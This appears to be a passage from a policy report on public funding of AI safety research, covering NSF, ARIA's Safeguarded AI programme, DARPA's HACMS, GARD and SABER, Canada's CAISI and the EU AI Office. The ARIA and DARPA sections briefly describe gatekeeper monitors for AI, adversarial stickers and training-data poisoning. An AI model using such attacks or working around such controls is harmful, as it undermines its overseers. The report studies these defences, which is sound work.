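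No member of Congress appears to have explained why NAIRR attracted a bill and the safety grants did not. One reason is probably that NAIRR has more potential users. The grant programme supported perhaps 20 teams, while researchers and students at any American university might find NAIRR useful, so a legislator can expect more constituents to benefit from it.

The companies' support probably helped too. Cloud and chip companies gain when students learn to use their products, even if they donate the computing. The safety programme had no similar group of companies supporting it.

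NAIRR also had earlier legal backing from the 2020 act. Members of both parties, including Obernolte, introduced an earlier version of his bill in July 2023, six months before the pilot began. Their interest therefore predates the pilot, though the pilot may have strengthened their case.

The two programmes also differ in how much they need a law. NSF can open a small grant programme under its general powers and close it just as easily. A national computing service needs long-term contracts and the cooperation of several agencies, which are easier to arrange if Congress has approved the service. The lack of a bill for the safety grants is therefore weak evidence that legislators disliked them. On the same day as the NAIRR vote, the committee approved a separate bill requiring NSF to support training in how to build trustworthy AI.

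Like the CAISI bills, Obernolte's bill has until 3 January 2027 to become law. Even if it passes, NAIRR will need an appropriation each year.

### The foundation's budget in 2026 and 2027

The figures below come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The research figures exclude education, which the committee includes in the same total.

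| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole foundation | 9,060.0 | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 |
| Research | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 | 2,981.8 |
| Education | 1,172.0 | 938.3 | 427.7 |
| Staff and operations | 448.0 | 355.0 | 359.7 |

Congress gave NSF 3% less in 2026 than in 2025 but kept the research budget the same in cash terms. A new $10 million safety programme would have used about 0.1% of that budget, so a lack of money alone does not explain why NSF did not open one. Staffing may have been a tighter limit, because the account that pays the people who run peer review fell by 21%.

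Donald Trump's budget request for 2027 would cut NSF's research funding by 58%. NSF estimated that it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. The request includes $655 million for AI, which is less than NSF planned to spend on it in 2025, even though AI is one of the administration's priorities. The briefing has no separate figure for NAIRR. The request also includes $81.5 million to continue building a large computing facility in Texas, and the account that funds such construction would fall by only 31%. Funding for researchers' computing may therefore be cut less than the grants that pay their salaries.

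Congress may well reject most of the cut, as it did when Trump proposed one of similar size for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee said in November that its draft would let NSF continue its core research. But an authorization offers little protection against such a cut. In 2022 Congress authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, nearly five times what the President requested.

Trump has also changed who controls the grants. In August 2025 he ordered senior political appointees to review discretionary awards, which adds a step after experts give their advice. In April 2026 he dismissed all 22 members of the board that governs NSF and approves its criteria for peer review. The seats were still empty in July. Safety researchers now have to consider whether a topic will satisfy a political appointee as well as other scientists.

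The first three-year safety grants began to expire in late 2026, while NSF was still on stopgap funding. Zhao and Zhang, whose award came a year after those grants, told Adams that they planned to ask NSF for more money when their award ended. Their chance of getting it would have been a little under one in five at the 2026 success rate, and would be about one in fourteen under the President's budget.

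## ARIA and DARPA: safety research run by programme managers

NSF lets researchers propose their own questions, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, lets its programme managers choose them. The US government created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and Britain borrowed much of the design for its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which opened in 2023. ARIA's main programme on AI safety, Safeguarded AI, has a planned budget of £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. Since autumn 2025, ARIA has cancelled one part of the programme and redirected another.

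### What a programme manager does

A DARPA programme manager usually serves for three to five years. The manager must persuade the agency's leaders to fund a technical goal before dividing it into technical areas. Teams from universities and companies bid for contracts in each area, and the manager can later move money from a struggling team to a successful one.

ARIA calls its managers programme directors. Each works within an "opportunity space", a broad subject that the agency thinks other funders have neglected, and can also make small seed grants there. Funded teams report every quarter. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists 86 staff, 15 approved programmes and more than 200 research teams. ARIA's research agreements let it stop future payments with 60 days' notice, so a signed contract with ARIA is less secure than one with most funders.

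### Checking AI systems with proofs

Safeguarded AI started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent several years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. Developers normally test an AI system on many examples, which can miss a case where it fails. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow. Dalrymple wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check and limit what other AI systems do. ARIA compared the guarantees it hoped for to those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

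For an AI system that controls a power grid, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout compared with leaving the grid alone.
3. An AI system proposes a controller, along with a certificate showing that the controller meets the specification.
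4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.
5. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a simpler backup controller can take over if the two diverge.

This can work because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number, like its energy. If the number is lowest at the desired resting state and falls at every step from anywhere else, the system must move towards that state, so nobody has to simulate every possible path. Writing such a function by hand is infeasible for a grid with an AI controller, but researchers can train a neural network to find one and then check it.

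The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model leaves out ice storms, the proof does not cover them. Ammann accepts in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that these assumptions need the closest human scrutiny, and the programme funds tools to help people examine them.

The original plan had three technical areas: building the language and software for writing models and checking proofs, developing AI systems skilled at using these tools, and trying them in industry. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, most at universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa, with a few independent researchers. Together they are to produce a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. Other teams work on the software, on how people will use it, and on who should decide which risks are acceptable.

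### One grant cancelled and another call dropped

ARIA planned to give £18 million for the second area to a single non-profit. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, then opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

No one received the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon develop most of the skills the grant was meant to produce. Close to the deadline, he told ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would probably select nobody. Rowstron asked why they did not stop at once, and the chief executive agreed to stop.

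The decision was hard on the teams that had written proposals, but it was probably right. ARIA's rule is to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it, and this work no longer qualified. A conventional funder might have awarded the grant anyway because it had already announced the competition.

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second call for trials in areas such as energy and transport, and shifted its applications work towards cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. Existing trials continued, including one led by HASH, a start-up that interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and is building models of how medicines reach patients.

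Around the same time, Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him. Her revised plan moves the £18 million into the tools, and she concedes in it that international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot easily break into, even with AI.

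This is still safety research if the term includes protection against misuse. But the programme now does less to show that people could keep a very capable AI system within proven limits, which was the more unusual part of the original plan. ARIA has kept the programme's name and £59 million budget, so the change in purpose isn't visible from either.

### Money planned, committed and spent

ARIA spent £2.3 million on the Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space in 2024–25 and £14.6 million in 2025–26. Those sums include seed grants outside the programme, so Safeguarded AI had used at most about £17 million, or 29% of its budget, by March 2026, halfway through its planned life. To spend the rest by the end of 2027, ARIA would have to pay out about £24 million a year. Research programmes often spend slowly at first because teams need time to hire, and the cancelled grant must also have delayed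 some spending.

ARIA does not appear to publish a total for Safeguarded AI's signed awards. It lists large contract changes each quarter but not the programme each belongs to. The table shows five changes from April to June 2026, taken from ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026). Two of the recipients, HASH and Topos Research, have projects in Safeguarded AI. The other three work on closely related mathematics and software, and are probably part of the programme too.

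| Recipient | Earlier value, £ million | New value, £ million | Months added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASH | 0.8 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Ink & Switch | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Galois | 0.2 | 3.4 | 26 |
| Topos Research | 1.1 | 1.9 | 14 |
| Topos Institute (US) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 14 |
| Total | 5.9 | 17.7 | |

If all five belong to Safeguarded AI, ARIA added almost £12 million to the programme's contracts in three months, about two-thirds of the sum it had set aside for the cancelled grant. HASH's contract grew eightfold. The model is meant to work this way, with small first contracts and then much larger ones for the teams that do well. New entrants can receive far smaller sums, such as the £186,017 that ARIA (2026) granted to Timaeus for six months of research.

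By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but only some of the money for applications. It invited bids until July from teams that would build proven software and from others that would attack it. By early December it had not named the winners, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, but it had opened another call with no fixed deadline. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break what they build. In the summer ARIA had forecast £10 million for a call of this kind, shared with Scaling Trust, a programme on how AI agents can deal securely with one another.

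By December ARIA had moved Safeguarded AI from the Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space to another, Trust Everything, Everywhere, which spent only £0.3 million in 2025–26. If future accounts reflect the move, spending will appear to rise sharply in the new space and fall sharply in the old one, even if no project's funding has changed.

### What the ARIA Act protects

Unlike the AI Security Institute, ARIA has its own statute. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) created it as a separate legal body. ARIA must send Parliament an annual report and accounts, which the National Audit Office audits, but the Act otherwise leaves the choice of research to ARIA.

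The most unusual clause states that ARIA "may give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failing. ARIA is not required to favour such research, but the clause gives ARIA's chief executive, who answers to Parliament for the agency's spending, a legal basis for defending failed projects against charges of waste. It would not excuse careless spending, and ARIA's own policy accepts high scientific risk but very little financial risk.

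Ministers appoint ARIA's chair, decide how much money the agency receives and can attach conditions to that money. They can also give it binding orders on national security grounds, but they can block the chair's choice of a new chief executive only on those same grounds. The Act lets ministers dissolve ARIA by regulation, but not before February 2032, ten years after it passed. When Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, ARIA's sponsoring department, in July 2026, he could not have closed ARIA in the same way without a new Act.

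The Act does not guarantee funding, however. The minister "may make grants" but does not have to. ARPA-E, an American energy agency modelled on DARPA, was established in law well before it had a budget. The Act also does not mention AI safety, so ARIA could end Safeguarded AI at any time without breaking it, just as it cancelled the £18 million grant after a few conversations.

### A fast-growing agency

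The government first planned to give ARIA £800 million over about five years. In the June 2025 Spending Review, it promised at least £1 billion more for the four years to 2030 (Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025)). DSIT raised this to £1.22 billion in October and said it would look for chances to add more.

| £ million, cash | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
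|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's planned budget | – | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| ARIA's actual spending | 30.7 | 152.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Of which Mathematics for Safe AI | 2.3 | 14.6 | – | – | – | – |

If the plan holds, ARIA's budget will roughly double between 2025–26 and 2029–30, even after inflation of 2% or 3% a year. The same plan cut the AI Security Institute to a flat £60 million. ARIA's statute may explain some of the difference, but the government also saw ARIA as a source of new industries, and a science agency with a wide remit has more possible supporters than a testing institute.

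ARIA's funding increase came too early to be a reward for results. When the Treasury announced it, ARIA had spent only about £31 million in the previous financial year, and its first seed projects had finished a month earlier. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, took the increase as a sign of confidence in its work, but at that stage ministers could only have had confidence in its staff and design.

ARIA's spending on its Mathematics for Safe AI programme rose sixfold in 2025–26, but the programme's share of ARIA's research spending fell from 14% to 11% as other programmes got going. The increase does not yet count as scaling, because it came from a programme of fixed size reaching its busy years. To scale its safety research, ARIA would have to start new safety programmes as this one ends.

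ARIA also spent £32 million less than its limit in 2025–26. It does not try to spend the full amount, because managers who must spend everything by March have a reason to keep funding weak projects. But the Treasury may find it harder to justify £400 million a year if ARIA keeps returning money.

### Three DARPA programmes

DARPA has a much longer record and spends about $4 billion a year. In 2018 it promised more than $2 billion for AI over several years, with reliability as one of the aims.

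The closest precedent for Safeguarded AI is an older programme on ordinary software, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who started it, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Her teams rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles around components that had been mathematically proved correct. One of these was seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs separate, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot reach the rest. A team led by the company Rockwell Collins received about $18 million over four and a half years.

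DARPA hired professional hackers to test the results. They had broken into the original small drone easily, but found no way into the rebuilt version in six weeks, even with its source code. In a later test on a helicopter, they started with control of one part of the onboard computer and still could not disturb the flight. These were strong tests because the attackers knew so much about their target. The tests covered only some kinds of attack, though, and the proofs took a lot of expert labour. Ammann notes that the effort such proofs need has scaled badly with the size of the system, and she is betting that AI can now do much of the work.

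DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, dealt directly with machine learning. An attacker can fool an image-recognition system with a small, carefully designed pattern, such as a sticker that makes it mistake one object for another. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams that tried to build defences, while other teams tried to defeat those defences under common test conditions. The lasting products were mainly test software, data sets and training material that anyone can use. GARD found no general defence, and researchers can still fool such systems, but its attacks made weak defences easier to identify.

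In 2025 DARPA opened SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a team that attacks the AI in military equipment under realistic conditions, for example by corrupting training data or placing deceptive patterns in a camera's view. DARPA planned to run the programme for about two years, so it is too early to expect results. Moving from GARD to SABER makes sense, since a defence that holds in a laboratory may fail in a vehicle with mud on its camera.

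### Successors and adoption

Programmes that are built to end can be judged by whether they lead to later programmes and outside users, and HACMS has both. DARPA followed it with CASE, which built design tools for secure systems, and PROVERS, which aims to let ordinary engineers use proofs. Companies and universities now maintain seL4 through a foundation. The programme's founder and ideas have also reached ARIA, although this took almost ten years and most of the world's software still has no proofs.

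There is less evidence of what GARD achieved. In 2024 DARPA began passing GARD's work to the Pentagon office responsible for adopting AI, and a successor programme, SABER, continues research on the subject. Neither step shows that soldiers are using safer systems as a result. A successor can also mean that the first programme left the problem unsolved, so it is best treated as evidence of continued interest rather than of success.

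A successor to Safeguarded AI may be starting to appear. ARIA expected contracts under the joint call with Scaling Trust to last four years, and Galois's extension will probably run into 2028, both beyond the programme's planned end. Ammann hopes other people will put the tools to their most important uses after 2027. She has not yet settled who will maintain the software by then, and many publicly funded tools fall out of use because nobody maintains them.

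Other evidence is scarce. Grove (2026), in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, asked how the agency could prove its worth while UKRI was curtailing some of its own funding streams. ARIA's main published target for its research in 2025–26 was to open calls for seven new programmes, and it opened eight. That target measures activity, which is perhaps what a new funder has to measure at first. For Safeguarded AI, a better test would be whether a company or a power network chooses to use the tools without being paid to.

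### One person's theory, military aims and secrecy

The most common objection to the programme-manager model is that it relies too heavily on one person's judgement. Safeguarded AI's 22 theory projects all serve a single vision, and many use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics with few industrial uses so far. If the vision is wrong, most of the work may lose its purpose at once. NSF's 11 first-round safety projects, which peer reviewers chose, were less exposed to this risk because each had its own definition of safety. A programme can also stall if its director leaves or falls ill. ARIA has paused work on another programme, about helping societies make decisions, while that programme's director is on extended leave.

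ARIA can answer that one person can admit a mistake faster than a committee. Dalrymple's forecast of AI progress was wrong, and correcting it cost little because the £18 million was still unspent. The correction also needed a colleague willing to question the plan. ARIA has since added annual reviews of every programme, and it lists passive management and poor programme selection among its main risks. Those reviews would be more convincing if outsiders who doubted the underlying theory took part and ARIA published their comments.

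DARPA's military purpose narrows what it studies. It has more reason to care about a drone that misreads a sticker than about a chatbot that manipulates lonely people. Better assurance may also make armed forces more willing to use AI weapons, which some safety researchers would consider harmful. However, civilians can use the open software from both HACMS and GARD, and few civilian agencies could have paid hackers to attack a flying helicopter. ARIA avoids most of this problem because it is a civilian body, although ministers can give it security orders.

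Both agencies keep some of their work private. DARPA can classify results, and will probably have to withhold the weaknesses that SABER finds in equipment still in use. ARIA is exempt from Britain's Freedom of Information Act because ministers wanted to spare its small staff from answering requests. It publishes its larger payments and contracts, and work on Safeguarded AI's tools is open by default, though teams building applications may keep some of their work private. Secrecy is easier to justify for security flaws than for budgets. ARIA could show how much of Safeguarded AI's £59 million it has committed by adding the programme's name to the relevant entries in the lists it already publishes.

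## Canada and the European Union: a fixed five-year sum and a legal duty

Canada gave its AI safety institute a fixed sum for five years but passed no law specifically for it. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission lasting responsibility for overseeing the most capable AI models but reserves no money for the work.

### Where Canada's C$50 million goes

Canada's innovation minister launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with an "initial budget" of C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). That averages C$10 million a year, less than the American centre's US$10 million because the Canadian dollar is worth less. The money was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI in that year's federal budget.

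Like the American centre, the institute has no statute of its own. It is an office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry. The government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

More than half the money goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto charity that also helps run the national AI research strategy. The grant record from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists a C$27 million agreement running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, or about C$6.1 million a year. The other C$23 million has to cover the government's own research, the institute's office and its work with other countries.

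### How CIFAR chooses projects

CIFAR makes two main kinds of award. Catalyst Projects are small grants for new ideas. Solution Networks bring together people from several disciplines for two years to develop something others can use, such as a tool for courts.

CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) sets out the rules for the second group of Catalyst Projects. Applicants described their project in up to seven pages, and CIFAR's research council and outside experts scored the proposals. Possible benefit to society counted for 35% of the score, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' research record and the feasibility of the plan for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%.

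CIFAR opened the competition on 3 October 2025 and announced the winners on 28 March 2026. NSF took eight months to do the same in its first round of safety grants. CIFAR required projects to start before 31 March, the last day of the Canadian government's financial year, so the budget calendar probably determined how quickly it ran the competition.

To lead a project, a researcher had to be an academic at a Canadian university and an expert in the social sciences or humanities. Each project could receive up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Computing could make up at most 20% of the costs, or C$14,000 a year at the maximum grant, which is enough to run surveys with an existing chatbot but far too little to train a large model.

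The first ten Catalyst Projects each received C$100,000 for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The first two Solution Networks each received C$700,000 (Brooks, November 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Canada also put C$1 million into Britain's Alignment Project through CIFAR (Government of Canada, 2025), and it supports four Canadian teams in that project with up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

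| Announced | Awards | Projects | Total, C$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First Catalyst Projects | 10 | 1.0 |
| November 2025 | First Solution Networks | 2 | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | Canadian projects in the Alignment Project | 4 | 1.0 |
| March 2026 | Second Catalyst Projects | 8 | Just over 1.0 |
| Total | | 24 | About 4.5 |

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced awards worth about 17% of its C$27 million, although almost a third of the agreement's term had passed. Its actual spending was probably higher, because it also pays for staff, meetings and fellowships. In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, Davidson (2026) also credits the programme with work at two of the national AI institutes, including a Toronto study of 11 leading models. CIFAR then invited bids, due by 21 April, for up to three more networks, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research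 Program at CIFAR* (2026). Funding three more at the same level as the earlier ones would add C$2.1 million.

### A broad view of safety

CIFAR defines AI safety more broadly than Britain's AI Security Institute does. One of the two networks is trying to protect courts from AI-generated evidence, and the other is working to reduce bias against dialect speakers, the kind of subject that Peter Kyle removed from the British institute's remit. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the programme's co-directors said they would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

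The second group of Catalyst Projects has a similar emphasis. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes all eight:

- Michael Inzlicht at the University of Toronto is studying whether a chatbot's displays of empathy lead people to trust it too much and make worse medical decisions.
- Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, also at Toronto, will compare the political effect of repeated conversations with a chatbot to that of a single one.
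- A University of British Columbia team is developing a way to certify AI for particular professional roles, much as regulators license doctors.
- Economists and computer scientists at Waterloo and Cornell are testing ways for communities to steer a model's behaviour. One is quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same question costs more than the last, so people show how strongly they feel.

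These are sensible projects for small grants, because a good survey experiment can cost less than C$140,000. But few of them would help a developer stop an advanced model from deceiving its operators, so only part of the C$27 million would count under a narrow definition of AI safety research.

### What the government does itself

The National Research Council, Canada's federal research laboratory, carries out the projects that ministers and officials choose. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, reports that the council had started 13 of them, including work on detecting deepfakes, making robots safer and understanding the risks of AI agents. The briefing does not give their costs.

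The institute also tests models with other countries. It supplied Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu for joint tests that Singapore and Britain led. This is useful work for a small institute, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developer tested less. The institute relies on voluntary agreements for access to companies, such as its agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

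### The second C$50 million

In June 2026 Mark Carney's government promised another C$50 million to "expand the capabilities" of the institute. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and published evaluations of models, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The promise has no start date or duration.

The word "expand" suggests that this money comes on top of the first C$50 million. If the government spreads it over five years from 2026–27, the institute will have about C$20 million a year until March 2029, when the first sum runs out, and C$10 million a year for the two years after that. If it spends the new money by March 2029 as well, the institute will have almost C$27 million a year until then and nothing afterwards. Either plan would at least double the annual budget, but only temporarily.

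The federal budget of 5 November 2026 could have settled this, but BetaKit's *What’s in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) lists nothing in it for the institute. It does list several AI measures, including C$6.2 million for Canada's part in an international AI partnership. The government may have seen no need to repeat a promise from June.

On 3 December, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, gave the institute C$2 million for research on cyber defence, days after an apparent attack on federal computer systems (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). It is unclear whether this money is part of the C$50 million.

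The June increase was probably meant to build public trust in AI rather than to reward results. CIFAR's first one-year grants were only just ending, and its two networks were seven months old. The strategy describes public trust as a condition for wider use of AI, and it cites surveys in which half of Canadians saw AI as a threat to humanity and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. Ministers wanted businesses to adopt AI much faster, which gave them a reason to fund visible safety work whatever the institute had achieved.

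### C$150 million for one laboratory

Canada's largest commitment to AI safety research is to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, rather than to the institute. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Canada's share is three times the institute's original budget and about 33 times the value of the awards that CIFAR had announced by March.

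LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A good argument for a large payment to one laboratory is that it is hard to find out with grants of C$70,000 a year whether LawZero's Scientist AI can restrain other AI systems at a useful scale.

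Most of the money now depends on a single idea, which is also a risk for ARIA's Safeguarded AI. The payment has an industrial aim too, since Solomon presented it as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". Some of the computing and staff may therefore support general AI development. He later cited the C$150 million as proof of Canada's leading role in AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

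Canadian spending on AI safety is growing quickly, but most of the new money does not go through the institute or CIFAR. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that a small first programme grows into a large one. Canada could have made the same payment without the institute, because of Bengio's reputation and the wish to keep his laboratory in the country.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers many uses of AI, but its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, matter most for safety research. Since August 2025 developers have had to document these models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, and report incidents. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to belong to this group.

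Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these rules. It does so through the AI Office, which it set up by its own decision in January 2024, before the European Parliament passed the Act. The Commission can demand information from a developer and get access to a model to test it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British, American and Canadian institutes have no such powers.

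However, the Act makes only some of this work compulsory. It puts the Commission in charge of supervision and requires it to build expertise through the AI Office. The office "may" evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk, but it does not have to. An AI Office with very few technical staff could therefore read companies' reports, test almost nothing and still meet the Act's literal requirements.

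| Spending | Position under the AI Act | Sum or size |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who supervise models | The task is compulsory, the number of staff is not | More than 140 posts planned for the whole AI Office |
| Panel of independent scientists | Compulsory | Up to 60 members |
| Contractors who help to test models | Optional | €9.08 million tender in 2025 |
| Facilities for testing AI products | Optional, and older than the Act | About €220 million over five years, including national money |
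| Research grants | Optional | More than €1 billion a year for AI of every kind |

### How the Commission pays for it

In May 2024 the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in the AI Office. Many of them already worked on AI policy in the same department, so the planned increase in staff was smaller than that. In 2025 the Commission reported more than 125 staff. The office also promotes European AI companies and research, and only one of its five original units dealt specifically with safety.

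Employing 125 people would cost roughly €12.5 million to €24 million a year, based on the Commission's standard costings, which range from about €100,000 for a contract employee to almost €190,000 for a permanent official. Supervising models would account for only part of that. According to published comparisons of safety institutes, the office's start-up budget was about €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing programmes.

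One of those programmes, Digital Europe, pays for computing, digital skills and the use of AI. It supports the facilities in the table, where companies can test AI products for hospitals, farms, factories and cities. These facilities help make products reliable, but they were not designed to find out whether an advanced model could assist a terrorist.

The clearest spending on model safety is the tender of 2025. The Commission offered €9.08 million for outside specialists to help the AI Office assess the most powerful models. It divided the work into six parts, covering:

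- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society
- software for testing AI agents

If the contractors spread the work over three years, it will cost about €3 million a year. The work supports enforcement, and the Commission decides what it needs to know. The results may stay confidential because they concern a company's unreleased model or could help an attacker.

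Grants under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, fund open research. They support, for example, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities, institutes and companies that started work in 2022, two years before the Act came into force. The Act does not oblige the Commission to keep funding such research. The EU puts €1 billion or more into AI each year but sets no fixed share for safety, so readers cannot tell from that total how much safety research receives.

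### Whether the duty brought matching money

The Act has probably led to some funding, because the Commission would have had little reason to hire people to inspect advanced models, or to pay contractors to test them, without rules to enforce.

But the sums are small for the task. The EU's tender is worth about €3 million a year, while Britain planned to give its institute £60 million a year without a statute. Even if half of the AI Office's salary bill went on supervising models, the EU would still spend far less than Britain, although it has a much larger economy and the power to punish companies.

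Critics have made the same point about staffing. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, called in 2025 for many more people in the AI Office, especially on safety. The Commission also had trouble hiring a lead scientific adviser for the office. It announced the post in May 2024 and was still looking for someone a year later. Pay is part of the problem. The office hired many of its first technical specialists on contracts starting at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances, while the British institute was offering up to £145,000 a year.

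The AI Act has no fee to cover the cost of supervising companies, although the EU could have included one. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the Commission charge the largest platforms a yearly fee for their supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide profits, and this raised about €45 million in the first year. The Commission also cannot keep AI Act fines for the AI Office, because they go into the EU's general budget.

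The AI Act requires national governments to give their own AI authorities adequate money and staff, but it has no equivalent requirement for the AI Office. The Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the office needs more resources. Supporters will be able to use that assessment to ask for more, but the Act does not oblige anyone to agree.

### A sum that ends and a task that continues

Canada's arrangement is more secure than the EU's in the short run for the researchers it pays. CIFAR has a signed agreement until March 2029, so it can plan two-year grants without waiting for each federal budget, though Canadian agreements of this kind normally depend on Parliament continuing to vote the money. CIFAR has no claim to further funding after the agreement ends. The AI Office's tasks have no end date, and only the European Parliament and national governments acting together can remove them.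 But the Commission can move staff to other work or let a contract lapse without changing the law.

Canada also moved faster. CIFAR awarded its first grants seven months after the institute opened. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. But the Commission used those years to build a system of supervision, which is broader than a grant programme, and the companies it supervises cannot opt out.

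Neither model is fully independent. CIFAR's researchers are well protected from ministers, because the research council and outside experts judge the proposals. The Canadian institute is more exposed, because it works with Cohere on safety research and testing while the government plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company. A damaging test result would be awkward for the institute's own ministry. The AI Office has a similar conflict, because it belongs to a department that wants European AI companies to succeed. Its legal powers make it less dependent on any company's goodwill, but no less subject to the Commission's political priorities.

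Canada's institute could grow sooner, since the government has already promised it a second C$50 million. The AI Office's next chance to grow is the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed almost doubling Horizon Europe to €175 billion and merging Digital Europe into a large new fund for European industry. A bigger total would make it easier to pay for safety work. But the merger could leave the AI Office competing for money with factories, defence and clean energy, and the duties in the AI Act would not determine how much it received.

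## Safety and ethics research inside the genome and nanotechnology programmes

Two American science programmes have funded research on their technology's risks from their own budgets. In the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, officials reserved a fixed share for ethics, and Congress later made that share compulsory. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000, must by law study risks, but no share of its budget is reserved for this, so agencies decide each year how much to spend. Funding for genome ethics has grown along with genome research. Spending on nanotechnology's risks rose much faster for a few years, but by 2024 it had fallen well below its 2010 level.

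### How the genome project came to reserve money for ethics

At a press conference in October 1988, James Watson, who was directing the genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the project's budget would pay for studies of its effects on society. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, trace the decision partly to the history of eugenics, which had led American states to sterilise people on a large scale. People had also begun to fear that healthy people could lose jobs or health insurance because of a genetic test, and that doctors would be able to predict many diseases long before they could treat them.

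NIH called the subject ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) and invited the first grant applications in March 1989. It initially gave ELSI 3% of its genome budget, planned to raise the share to 5% within three years, and did so in 1991. Jean McEwen, who later directed the programme, recalled in an article by NHGRI (2014) that it began "almost as an afterthought". NIH's genome centre is now called the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

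The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the Human Genome Project, had not reserved any of its genome budget for ethics research when Al Gore, then a senator, questioned one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Gore said that reserving money would signal whether the department was serious about ethics. The department then set aside a steady 3%.

### What the 1993 law requires

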